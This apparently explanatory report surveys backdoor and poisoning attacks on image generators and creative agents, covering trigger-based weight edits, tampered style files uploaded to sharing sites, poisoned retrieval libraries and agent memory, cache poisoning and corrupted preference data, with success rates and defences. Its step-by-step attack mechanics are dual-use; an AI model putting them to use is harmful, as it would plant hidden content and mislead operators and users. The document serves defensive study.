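### How the attacks compare

Lin and colleagues ran nine attacks and grouped them by what the trigger changes. For most attacks, GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about whether each picture contained the attacker's content and then whether it contained the rest of what the prompt described. The table shows some results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID was calculated from the model's pictures for prompts without the trigger.

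| Attack | What the trigger does | Attacker's content appears | Rest of the prompt survives | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Adds a small picture in a corner | 99.6% | 89.7% | 21.3 |
| BiBadDiff | Adds a small picture in a corner | 34.1% | 25.7% | 105.2 |
| BadT2I | Makes the image black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% | 19.0 |
| Rickrolling | Makes the image black and white | 96.3% | 65.9% | 19.1 |
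| BadT2I | Replaces a dog with a cat | 40.3% | 82.2% | 18.0 |
| Rickrolling | Replaces a dog with a cat | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.3 |
| EvilEdit | Replaces a dog with a cat | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.7 |

Attacks that added something to a picture worked better than attacks that replaced something in it. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because an addition doesn't conflict with the prompt. In the dog-to-cat task, no attack was good at both replacing the dog with a cat and keeping the rest of the scene. Rickrolling nearly always produced the cat but lost the rest of the scene, while BadT2I kept the scene but usually failed to produce the cat.

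Additions to an agent's work are also easier to mistake for artistic choices than substitutions are. Viewers might take a small mark in the corner for a signature, and an occasional black-and-white picture would look deliberate. Someone is more likely to check if a work titled after a dog shows a cat.

BiBadDiff performed by far the worst of the attacks in the table, and it is the only one that works purely by poisoning a small part of a training set, as someone who posts images online would have to. It had worked better in its original tests, which Lin and colleagues think is because those tests used very simple prompts. By contrast, EvilEdit needs no training data and took 17 seconds to edit the weights. These results suggest that a downloaded model is a more likely source of a working backdoor than a scraped dataset, though one weak attack is limited evidence about data poisoning in general.

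### Triggers an agent could set off by itself

Many early triggers were odd characters or words that a person would rarely type by accident. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead used a prompt's meaning as the trigger. Their attack, SemBD, responds to a combination of subject, action, object and place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however it is worded.

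This works because prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The team edited the denoiser layers that read the prompt so that 11 wordings of the trigger scene had the same effect on them as a prompt for a different scene. All 100 new wordings they then tried set off the backdoor. Across five pairs of trigger and target scenes, the average success rate was 99.9% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% in Stable Diffusion XL.

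On ordinary prompts, the tampered Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 23.8 and a CLIP score of 25.3, compared with 24.5 and 26.4 for the clean model. Neither difference would alarm an operator. In the same comparison, the FIDs for Rickrolling and BadT2I were within half a point of the clean model's.

However, an incomplete trigger can still activate the backdoor. When a prompt described the scene but left out the place, the backdoor activated 18% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30% in Stable Diffusion XL. When the prompt left out the subject, the rates were 7% and 38%. With two parts missing, the rate was 2% or less, and unrelated prompts never activated the backdoor.

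This kind of trigger can work well against an agent that regularly returns to the same scene, even if it never writes the same prompt twice. An attacker who has seen the agent's past work can choose that scene as the trigger. Retraining on clean pictures may not help. After the team fine-tuned the tampered Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a clean dataset, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

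Rare words could also come up by chance if the model holds enough backdoors. *Awakening the Hydra* simulated eight attackers who modify the same public model one after another. Each backdoor needs a rare word next to an ordinary one, so that "sunglass" gives sunglasses but "sunglass" with the rare word gives a sandwich. With 500 such backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the paper's method, Hydra, still succeeded about 95% of the time. Pictures for ordinary prompts matched their text 93% of the time, against 96% for the clean model, and FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. Rickrolling, another attack method, fell to 62% success with the same number of backdoors. All eight attackers used the same method and targeted different words, so attackers whose changes conflicted might do worse.

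Suppose an agent like Botto builds each prompt from ten words, drawn evenly from a list of 10,000 that includes the rare trigger words. Any given pair of words would appear in about one prompt in 1.1 million. At 70,000 pictures a week, a backdoor triggered by one pair would activate about once every 16 weeks, and 500 such backdoors would activate about 30 times a week in total. The real rate depends on the word list, but it grows in proportion to the number of backdoors.

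In their designers' tests, several of the newer attacks also got past some existing detectors.

### Style files from public sites

The correction in a LoRA style file is the product of two small matrices, B and A. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + α · BA

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than m or n. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and r is 32, the correction takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The user sets the strength α, usually between 0 and 1.

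A style file is often only 2 to 200 megabytes, so people can download many of them and combine several in one model. An artist can get an oil-brush look without training anything, and an operator can change an agent's style by swapping a file. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study in which the sharing site Civitai trained 868,069 style files a month. Users choose among them by preview pictures, descriptions and ratings. They have no practical way to tell what else a file does, because people can't interpret the numbers it contains.

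Chen and colleagues (a different group from the SemBD team) took seven popular style files from Civitai, including ones for oil painting, manga line art and 3D rendering, and made tampered copies with a method they call PoisonLoRA. They trained some copies to imitate the original file but add hidden content when a particular ordinary word appeared. Each of these copies required fewer than 20 pictures, all generated by the original file. Other copies respond only to a secret phrase that the attacker could sell. Those required no pictures and took about 17 seconds to make.

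The team tested each kind of hidden content on five style files, with 500 pictures per setting. Their base model was DreamShaper, a community version of Stable Diffusion.

| Hidden content | Trigger | Success rate | Appears on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike logo | "sportswear" | 91–96% | 0–4% |
| Link to a fake phishing site | A common word such as "sexy" | 86–98% | 0% |
| Sexual images | Secret phrase | 85–99% | 0–4% |
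| Gore | Secret phrase | 90–100% | 0% |

With the untampered files, the Nike logo appeared in about 4% of pictures when the prompt contained "sportswear". Older poisoning methods raised that to 7% at most when a fifth of the 50 training pictures were poisoned. Putting a logo into a style file therefore takes deliberate effort, and a few stray branded photos in someone's training folder probably wouldn't be enough.

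Most of the tampered files kept their quality. On ordinary prompts, their CLIP scores were 98–103% of the originals'. When people compared pairs of pictures, they chose the tampered file's picture 40–60% of the time, depending on the style. The gore files did worse, with CLIP scores falling to 82–92% of the originals' when the prompt included the style's own keyword.

The researchers also uploaded tampered files to Civitai and to Liblib, a Chinese sharing site, and ran them on the sites' own image generators. Both sites accepted the files; their automatic checks cover pictures and duplicate uploads, not what the weights do. On Civitai, the logo appeared in 96–100% of triggered pictures. It still appeared in at least 94% after the team switched to other base models, and in 100% after five successive merges with harmless style files. An operator who builds an agent's style from several merged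 files could therefore unknowingly pass on a backdoor.

The files produced the logo without the trigger word more often on Civitai than in the laboratory. On Civitai, it appeared in 4–9% of such pictures, depending on the style file. For one file, the rate ranged from 8% to 24% depending on the sampler, the procedure that schedules the denoising steps. These figures come from batches of only 100 pictures, but they don't fit the paper's claim that false triggers are close to zero.

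Attack success also depends on the style file's strength setting, α. With the manga file, most of the attacks rarely worked at α = 0.5 but succeeded more than 90% of the time at α = 1. Combining a tampered file with a more heavily weighted harmless one reduced the phishing attack's success rate from 83% to 29%, but the rate rose back to 73% when the prompt used both files' style keywords. Operators are safer using style files at low strength, but an attacker can scale up the correction before uploading the file.

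Chen and colleagues kept their tampered files private and deleted them afterwards. The experiment shows that such files can get onto the sites, but not how common they are, because the team didn't survey the sites for other people's tampered files. Both sites acknowledged the findings but announced no detailed plans.

### Branding without a trigger word

The Silent Branding Attack (Jang and colleagues, 2025) needs no trigger. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker poisons a training set with logos, so that the resulting model produces images with visible logos that nothing in the prompt explains. A related attack, SilentBadDiffusion, makes a model reproduce copyrighted pictures.

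Many people generate a picture with one model and edit it with another. Sun and colleagues hid a faint logo in the first picture so that the editing model would draw it visibly. They changed the colour values of the pixels in the logo's area by 2, on a scale that normally runs to 255. A standard estimate of human vision put this change below what an average viewer would notice, but the editing model may still detect it. In one example, the first picture shows a dog against a dark background. When the user asks the editing model to have the dog drive a car, the car has a Mercedes badge.

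In one of the two setups tested, a dishonest image service adds a logo after generating the picture. The logo then appeared in 52% of pictures edited by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37% of those edited by GPT Image 1.5, compared with about 3% when nobody had hidden anything.

In the other, the attacker fine-tunes the open model FLUX.1-dev on 1,000 generated pictures so that the model itself hides the logo. When the model hid a logo, the editors drew it 44% of the time with Gemini and 43% with GPT. The hidden logo had been too faint to notice in about three quarters of those cases, so the attack both worked and stayed hidden 32% of the time on average. That rate would be lower across all the model's pictures, because it didn't hide a logo in every one. CLIP scores fell slightly but still indicated a good match with the prompts.

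For comparison, the team fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with the Silent Branding method. The resulting model produced logos only for Apple and McDonald's, and all of them were visible. Silent Branding's original purpose never required a faint logo, so this test is a poor measure of how well the method achieves that purpose.

Sun and colleagues' attack depends on fairly narrow conditions. A hidden Mercedes logo appeared in 45% of pictures when the user asked for a car but in only 4% when the user asked for a bag, and the main tests used only edits related to the logo. The logo also needs a plain area to hide in, so Sun and colleagues trained the poisoned model to make pictures with small subjects and large, empty backgrounds. That change in composition might be obvious long before a logo appeared if an agent's work is usually crowded, but it would not stand out if the agent already worked in a minimalist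 style.

Sun and colleagues defend against this by repainting plain backgrounds before editing, which prevented the logo from appearing in 87% of cases with the dishonest service and 92% with the poisoned model. This is a reasonable precaution for product photos, but it is harder for an artist to accept because the empty background may be the point of the picture.

### How many works must a curator inspect?

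A hypothetical agent makes pictures in an oil-painting style. (Botto's rules exclude such narrow models.) Its operator downloads a tampered style file meant to add a logo to the picture when the prompt contains the word "sportswear", which appears in 1.1% of the agent's prompts. If the attack succeeds 92% of the time, about 1% of the agent's pictures contain the logo.

A curator who looks at n randomly chosen pictures has a 0.99ⁿ chance of seeing no logo. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the curator needs

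0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 pictures. For low rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Share of pictures with the logo | Pictures to inspect |
|---|---|
| 24% | 11 |
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 24% and 4% rows are the highest and lowest rates at which the logo appeared without its trigger word in the Civitai tests of different styles and samplers. Users would quickly notice tampering in a file that produced the logo so often without the trigger.

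If a logo appears in 1% of an agent's pictures, a curator needs to look at 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agent that releases one work a week, as Botto does, takes almost six years to release that many, and a full year of releases has only a 41% chance of including the logo. If the curator checks unreleased candidates, one batch the size of Botto's weekly 350 is enough.

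Seeing one logo is also not enough to reveal a pattern. A single swoosh on a shirt looks like something the model picked up from ordinary photos, and Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could claim it was. A viewer would have to look at 473 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing two logos. Spreading the work across a community may not help much. If Botto's voters faced the same problem, three or four pictures in a weekly batch would have the logo, and dozens of people would see each one. But most voters look at only a small part of the pool, so few would see two.

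The calculation assumes that the curator always recognises the logo and that the logos are spread evenly. A curator who overlooks half of them needs 598 pictures. Uneven spread is a bigger problem, because prompts follow themes. If the agent spends one season on sport, most of the year's logos will fall in that season, and 299 pictures from any other season may contain none. Voters can also raise the share of logo pictures among the released works above 1% by favouring them, or lower it by rejecting them, which makes the tampering harder to detect. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would probably not show up in a sample of any size until someone used the phrase.

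## What happens when an agent's reference library or memory is poisoned?

An attacker can steer an agent that looks things up before it works by planting a few entries in its library or memory, without changing the model's weights. In tests on question-answering systems, five false texts were often enough to control the answer to a chosen question. Few tests have targeted image generators directly, and the attacks in those tests had weaker effects. In one, planted reference pictures made the generator produce the attacker's chosen subject a little over half the time. Deleting a planted entry doesn't end its influence if the agent has already saved its own notes or pictures based on it.

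### How retrieval works

Retrieval draws on a library of texts, images or both. An encoder turns every item into a vector in advance. When an agent needs material, the system follows four steps.

1. The encoder f converts the request q into a vector.
2. The system scores every stored item d by its similarity to the request, usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

   s(q, d) = f(q) · f(d) / (|f(q)| |f(d)|)

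3. It ranks the items by score and keeps the top k. In the experiments below, k ranges from 1 to 50.
4. It passes those k items to the generating model along with the request.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The system has to retrieve the planted item, and the item then has to change what the model produces. The chance of success is therefore

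P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(result changes, given retrieval)

Even a planted item that ranks first does nothing if the model ignores it.

### Text libraries

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025, meets each of the two conditions with a separate part of each planted text. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes how each text opens with the target question, which brings its vector close to the question's vector, and continues with a false statement written like an encyclopedia entry. With five such texts per question, the system gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

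When Bin Munir and colleagues ran the attack themselves, it succeeded on 64% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set. The share of correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%. Their system retrieved 50 passages per question, so the five false ones made up a smaller share, which may explain the lower success rates. But retrieving more passages is not a reliable defence. A later attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) did about as well with 30 retrieved texts as with 5, and succeeded 97% of the time in one test.

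All of these figures are for attacks on question answering in which the attacker knew the exact question in advance, whereas a creative agent writes its own requests. Botto's system also rewords each request before searching, but rewording offers little protection by itself because encoders give paraphrases similar vectors. The attacker's main difficulty is guessing the topic, and some topics are easy to guess. For example, an agent with a consistent practice is likely to look up its own style repeatedly.

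The other difference, which favours the attacker, is that a request for "a colour that suits this theme" has no right answer, whereas a factual question has one that the model may already know.

### Libraries that contain pictures

Liu and colleagues attacked systems that retrieve pictures paired with text. For example, a user might show the system a photo of the White House and ask which building it is, while the attacker wants it to answer "Buckingham Palace". For each question, they planted five pairs in a library of 481,782, about 0.001% of the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time.

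In that version the picture and its text didn't match, so a person who checked the entry might notice. A version with matching pictures and text succeeded 94% of the time, but the attacker needed full knowledge of the encoder to build it. Rewording requests weakened the matching version and barely affected the mismatched one, while removing duplicates did the reverse, so an operator would need both defences.

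In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted only pictures and had no control over any text. They took a genuine picture that answered a question and had an image editor change only the detail that gave the answer. For the question of how many toes a rooster has, the editor changes the foot. A captioning model mostly describes the whole bird, so the caption stays harmless and the picture is still easy to find. When the question directs the answering model to the foot, the model gives the wrong number of toes.

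The team planted one picture for each question, and the system retrieved only one picture each time. The table gives the share of questions for which it retrieved the planted picture. COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of everyday photographs, served as the rest of the library.

| Captioning model | Library | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 30,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | COCO | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |
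| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flickr30k | 97.9% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | COCO | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Flickr30k | 91.4% | 75.1% | 67.0% |

A bigger library made the planted picture less likely to be retrieved, but a thirtyfold increase never cut the retrieval rate by more than about a third. Better captions helped the attacker by making the planted picture easier to find. Across the systems tested with 30,000 pictures, the whole attack succeeded 40% to 65% of the time. Even when a model could answer correctly without any picture, the planted one changed its answer more than 60% of the time on average.

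These rates are probably on the high side. The team counted only the 73% of attempts in which its editing procedure successfully made a picture. Also, a library of everyday photographs may hold few rival pictures of a rooster's foot, while an artist's reference library might hold hundreds of pictures of the artist's favourite subjects.

It isn't clear what the result means for image-making. An agent that retrieves the rooster as a reference may copy its pose and plumage but not the altered toes. An attacker who wants to affect a picture would do better to alter something the agent is likely to copy, such as the colours or the composition.

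### Direct tests on image generators

A retrieval-augmented diffusion model receives reference pictures as well as a prompt. In RDM, the design used for these tests, the denoiser gets the CLIP vectors of the library pictures closest to the prompt. *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BadRDM, the first well-known attack on such models. The attack poisons the library and retrains the encoder, so the attacker has to get a tampered encoder into the victim's system.

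*Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents an attack, JOB, that works without changing the encoder. JOB plants four pictures of each target among 50,000 others, then searches for a five-word phrase that makes the system retrieve them when added to any prompt. The search favours words that both bring up the planted pictures and produce the target. Adding "with a casually yellow treat" to "a photo of desk" worked, but adding only the word "banana" didn't.

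The table shows results for two versions of RDM on prompts in ordinary language. It also includes EvilEdit, the weight-editing attack from the previous section, for comparison.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Planted pictures retrieved | Attacker's content generated | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | – | 16.2–16.3 |
| EvilEdit | Model weights | 24–28% | 34% | 19.8–20.3 |
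| BadRDM | Library and encoder | 70% | 38–40% | 18.8–18.9 |
| JOB | Library, plus a phrase in the prompt | 74–78% | 53–57% | 17.1–17.7 |

JOB was the most effective attack and barely changed FID, so an operator who monitors general image quality would probably miss it. EvilEdit was less effective than it had been on Stable Diffusion, though the tasks were different. In its abstract, *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* attributes the weakness of earlier attacks to conflict between the retrieved images and the prompt. If that is right, a clean reference library may partly protect an agent from a tampered base model.

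Part of JOB's 53–57% success rate may come from the wording of its phrases rather than the planted pictures, because the phrases partly describe their targets. JOB uses "with vivid orange black stripes" for a tiger and "centered by a glowing mountain" for a volcano. Any image model might draw something tiger-like when asked for orange and black stripes.

JOB also requires the phrase to appear, and random words would hardly ever produce it. But retrieval matches by meaning, so a prompt that describes a glowing mountain in other words might retrieve the same pictures.

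The number of references retrieved also affects how well an attack works. JOB worked best when the system retrieved four pictures, the same number the attacker had planted, and became less reliable as the system retrieved unrelated pictures alongside them. An operator could therefore weaken this kind of attack by retrieving more references, but the generated pictures would follow each reference less closely.

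### Caches of earlier images

To save computing time, some image services also store the half-finished grids from earlier requests, which users never see. When a new prompt resembles an old one, the system starts from the old grid and skips the first steps. Sun, Jie and Liu (2025) examined this technique, called approximate caching, in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by rebuilding Adobe's caching system, NIRVANA.

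If a prompt's CLIP similarity to a stored prompt is above about 0.65, NIRVANA treats it as a match and can skip up to half of the denoising steps. The early steps fix a picture's layout, so the new picture takes its composition from the old one. An attacker can send the service ordinary-looking prompts that include a logo. If the service stores the results, other people's similar prompts start from a grid that already contains the logo.

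The attacker first has to find out what other users ask for. The team did this by sending test prompts and timing the replies, since the system responds faster when a prompt matches a stored one. Recovering one stored prompt took a median of 4,385 tries. The team then added each of six logos to 50 recovered prompts, giving 300 poisoned prompts, and replayed a million real user prompts through the system.

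With the FLUX model, 3,646 of the million prompts matched a poisoned entry, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed a logo. With Stable Diffusion 3, more prompts matched (4,931) but fewer pictures showed a logo (1,360), because the weaker model often lost the logo in the remaining steps.

The FLUX result is about one picture in 475. At that rate, an agent that ordered 70,000 pictures a week from such a service would get about 147 with a logo. The actual number could be very different, because prompts made of random words would seldom match anyone else's, while an agent with a fixed subject might match the same poisoned entry every week. An agent that runs its own generator with a private cache isn't exposed to other users.

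The cache affects the work even when nobody attacks it. Sun and colleagues note that reusing the same stored grid reduces variety because the pictures share a structure. An operator who sees an agent's compositions becoming repetitive might suspect the votes or the model, when the cause is the image service's cost-saving cache.

### How memory poisoning differs

Other people write most of an agent's reference library, but its memory also contains what the agent writes about itself, such as Botto's session logs. One bad entry in the memory can therefore lead to more.

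AgentPoison (2024) plants examples in an agent's memory or library together with a trigger. When a request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the planted examples and imitates them. This attack requires write access to the store, but MINJA (2025) only requires talking to the agent. The attacker sends requests designed to make the agent save a harmful record, which it later retrieves for another user. Both papers test their attacks on agents that do tasks such as answering questions or handling medical records, not on creative agents. MINJA is more relevant to a creative agent that talks to its audience and remembers the conversations.

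### Memory drift without an attacker

An agent's memory can also go wrong without an attack. Long-running agents often summarise old entries to save space, then summarise the summaries, and small changes at each step can add up. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. A first summary drops "mild". A later one turns "likes spicy food" into "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings.

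They measure this drift by comparing the current memory M after T updates with a reference K, an unaltered record of the original observations:

δ(M_T, K) = 1 − cos(E(M_T), E(K))

E is a fixed encoder. A δ of 0 means that the two vectors point the same way, and larger values mean more drift.

Lam and colleagues propose a framework called SSGM, in which the agent regularly corrects its working memory by checking it against the original record. If each weekly summary adds at most 0.01 to the drift δ, drift could reach 0.52 after a year without correction. With a correction every four weeks, it stays at or below 0.04, plus any error the correction leaves behind. The argument depends on the correction working, which the paper doesn't test experimentally.

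The measure has weaknesses when applied to an artist. One false sentence in a memory of 15,000 articles would hardly change the vector for the whole memory, so an operator would have to compare entries topic by topic. Encoders may also give "muted red" and "vivid red" similar vectors, even though the pictures would look quite different.

A more basic problem is that K, the original record, contains what the agent observed, whether or not it was true. If that record includes a false newsletter item, checking against it restores the falsehood. SSGM's correction step is therefore much better suited to correcting drift from summarising than to correcting poisoning.

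### A false note about a signature palette

A hypothetical agent paints harbours in greys and dull blues. Before each session, it searches its memory for "the artist's signature palette" and gives the three closest entries to the language model that writes its prompts. The entries are normally a catalogue essay, an interview and a review that all mention grey and blue.

An attacker gets one sentence into a newsletter that the agent's research software collects: "The artist's signature palette is acid green and pink." The sentence repeats the search terms, so it ranks first. The table is based on three assumptions: the model follows the sentence, the agent saves a log of each session describing its "signature palette", and these logs also outrank the essay. The operator deletes the newsletter item after the third session.

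| Session | Entries the model receives | What the agent saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False note, essay, interview | Log of a green-and-pink harbour |
| 2 | False note, first log, essay | Second log |
| 3 | False note, first and second logs | Third log |
| 4 (false note deleted) | First, second and third logs | Fourth log |

Deleting the note before the first session would have stopped the attack. By the fourth session, deleting it makes no difference, because the agent wrote all three entries itself. A fact-checker would also accept them, since the agent did paint those harbours in green and pink.

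The attack is weakest in the first session, when two of the three entries contradict the note. A model that followed the majority would ignore the note, and the attack would fail. An attacker could get around this by planting two notes, which takes little effort. The agent's audience might also hinder the attack by voting against the new colours. The next section covers how votes feed back into the work.

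The pictures can also outlast the note if the agent uses its old work as a starting point for new work. Such a picture may even look normal. Sun and colleagues, who experimented with near-invisible logos, explain that common editing models regenerate the whole image even for a small change, so they can pick up a faint mark anywhere in it. Pictures of harbours with large areas of plain sky would suit such a mark.

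### Filters and their cost

TRIS, the defence by Bin Munir and colleagues, checks retrieved passages in three layers before the model reads them. The first groups the passages using a second encoder and keeps only the largest group. The second discards passages whose opening words closely copy the question. The third has a language model answer the question without the passages, then drops any that strongly contradict its answer. By default, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree.

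| Question set | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Accuracy compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 2 points lower |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 16 points lower |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 6 points lower |

HotpotQA's questions require facts from several documents, and the filter sometimes removed a document that was needed. In the same tests, an aggressive setting of another defence, RobustRAG, reduced accuracy much more. It cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA to 1%, but only 5% of answers were correct.

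Attackers who know about the filter succeed more often. When they paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the attack on Natural Questions succeeded 32% of the time. Running the language-model check on every request reduced this to 15%. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know which second encoder the filter uses.

The default filter adds about 12 milliseconds to a request, while the full language-model check adds 16 to 19 seconds. That is a long wait in a chat window, but an artist can tolerate it. If an agent made 300 lookups a week, the full check would add about an hour and a half a week.

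The accuracy of the checks is the bigger worry for a creative agent. The language-model check compares each passage with what the model learned in training, which probably included little about the palette of a little-known artist. TRIS keeps passages that it can't judge, so the false note would stay. The grouping layer could do harm too. By the third session in the harbour example, most entries about the palette describe it as green and pink, so a filter that keeps the largest group might throw out the essay. It might also throw out the unusual references that an artist finds most useful.

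Source labels are a simpler measure. SSGM, the framework from Lam and colleagues, requires each memory entry to have a cryptographic signature from a trusted source before the agent may use it. This would stop a stranger from inserting entries under someone else's name, but not the newsletter item, which did come from the newsletter. A more useful label for an artist might separate what others have written about the work from what the operator has confirmed, so that the agent uses only confirmed entries to answer questions about its own style.

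SSGM also gives each entry a weight that falls with the time Δτ since the agent last successfully retrieved it:

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here η sets how fast the weight falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, an entry untouched for 90 days drops to 0.05, while one that the agent uses every week never falls below 0.79. This clears out neglected entries, but the false note about the palette would keep one of the highest weights in the memory because the agent keeps using it.

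SSGM's other safeguard rejects new entries that contradict a protected set of core facts. If "works in greys and dull blues" were a core fact, the check would reject the green-and-pink note, but it would also reject the agent's own decision to try green and pink. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict checks can stop an agent from adapting to real changes, and they leave the problem open.

### Append-only memory and restore points

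If a bad entry gets through, the operator needs a way to undo it. An append-only memory never overwrites entries. It adds corrections as new entries, and the system works out its current state by replaying all the entries in order. SSGM pairs such a log with an editable working memory, so the operator can return to an earlier state.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a working example, a general-purpose agent that ran for one operator over 23 days. Its memory consists of ten append-only stores, and the system regularly saves copies to a version-control repository. Each stored fact can be traced to the cycle of work that created it, which would help find the source of a bad picture. The log grew to 24,035 entries over 19 days of operation, roughly 1,265 a day, so keeping everything appears practical at that scale. Brady reports no poisoning test, and one agent with one operator is weak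 evidence that recovery would work under attack.

Some of Springdrift's rules for managing memory might even help an attacker. Confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default, and when two facts conflict, the system keeps the one with higher confidence. A true fact stored at 0.9 would fall to 0.225 after 60 days, so if the system compares the reduced values, it would keep a new false fact stored at 0.5 instead.

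The longer the poisoning goes unnoticed, the more memory the agent loses when its operator restores an old copy. If the harbour agent's operator notices the green after three months and goes back to the day before the newsletter item arrived, the agent loses three months of memory, most of which may have nothing to do with colour. The operator could save the rest by replaying the log without the false note and the sessions that used it, but only if each session log lists the entries the agent retrieved. Neither method changes the pictures the agent has already released.

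## Can votes, ratings and the agent's own past work pull its style off course over time?

Votes can pull an agent's style off course so slowly that no single week looks wrong. A model that learns from votes picks up whatever bias they contain, and if the model also decides what people vote on next, a small bias can grow. In experiments on image generators, corrupting 2% of the preference data usually made a generator add an attacker's chosen content to pictures of a particular subject. No one appears to have tested this on a creative agent. Botto's vote counting gives some protection against one rich voter, but much less against one person with many accounts.

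### From choices to scores

Botto's voting page shows two images and asks which one the voter prefers. Developers of image generators often collect ratings in pairs too, because people find it easier to say which of two pictures is better than to mark each out of ten. From these choices they train a reward model, which gives each picture x made for a prompt p a score r(p, x). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the difference between two scores matters:

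P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(p, A) − r(p, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

A developer can use the scores to select finished pictures, which leaves the generator unchanged, or to fine-tune the generator so that it makes more high-scoring pictures. This kind of fine-tuning is often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

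Botto only selects images, but votes also change its prompts. In Botto's own example, an image with floral elements is popular, so the prompt generator uses more floral words and the taste model lets more floral images through. Voters can also downvote a picture to discourage similar ones.

### BadReward

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed in *BADREWARD* that an attacker can corrupt a reward model without voting, just by submitting pictures for other people to rate. An early version of the paper tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo. The results below come from a later revision, which used Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

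Suppose the attacker wants every picture of an old person to include eyeglasses.

1. The attacker writes prompts that contain the trigger, "old", but don't mention glasses.
2. For each prompt, the attacker generates a good picture without glasses (x_b), a worse picture without glasses, and a target picture with glasses (x_t).
3. The attacker alters the good picture slightly, searching for the x that minimises

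   ‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖², with no colour value more than 8 away from x_b on a scale of 0 to 255

Here g is the reward model's image encoder. As with Nightshade, x still looks like the good picture, but its vector is close to the target's.
4. The attacker submits x and the worse picture for rating. Raters honestly prefer x, and the reward model learns to associate "old" and the features of glasses with a high score.

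This plan depends on how raters behave, so Duan and colleagues tested that on 120 pairs of pictures, with three raters per pair. The majority preferred the altered picture in 92% of pairs and flagged under 1% as suspicious. The team acknowledges that the test was small.

The main experiments used a public set of 44,900 human preferences, with 2% of the pairs (roughly 900) poisoned, to train two kinds of reward model. Before poisoning, the models scored the picture with the attacker's content higher in 8% to 56% of test pairs, depending on the subject. After poisoning, they scored it higher in 88% to 100%.

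The team then fine-tuned the generators by two methods. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the generator on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the generator make several pictures for a prompt and scores them with the reward model. Each picture's advantage is

A = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

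Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely, then repeats with new pictures. The table shows how often the attacker's content appeared in response to the trigger, as judged by at least two of three AI models.

| Trigger and added content | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Traffic accident": blood | 3% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
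| "Attractive lady": black skin | 2% | 88% | 52% | 2% | 88% | 68% |
| "CEO": bald | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| "Fruit": strawberry | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| "Cat": anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| "Old": eyeglasses | 27% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 92% | 88% |

The attack mostly failed to turn Stable Diffusion 3.5's cats into anime. The researchers think this is probably because the model hardly ever draws cats in a flat anime style, so GRPO had nothing to reward. A clean copy drew none in 256 attempts. Stable Diffusion XL drew a few, and the attack worked on it.

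General quality barely changed on prompts without a trigger, where CLIP scores moved by less than 1% and FID improved slightly. On prompts with a trigger, FID rose by 18% to 21% and CLIP scores fell by 3% to 6%, partly because the pictures contained something that wasn't in the prompt.

Duan and colleagues also compared BadReward with Nightshade and another method that poisons the pictures used for fine-tuning. BadReward beat both in 7 of 12 combinations of generator and subject if we take the better of its DPO and GRPO results each time, but in only 8 of 24 comparisons if we count them separately. Poisoning preferences therefore looks about as dangerous as poisoning pictures.

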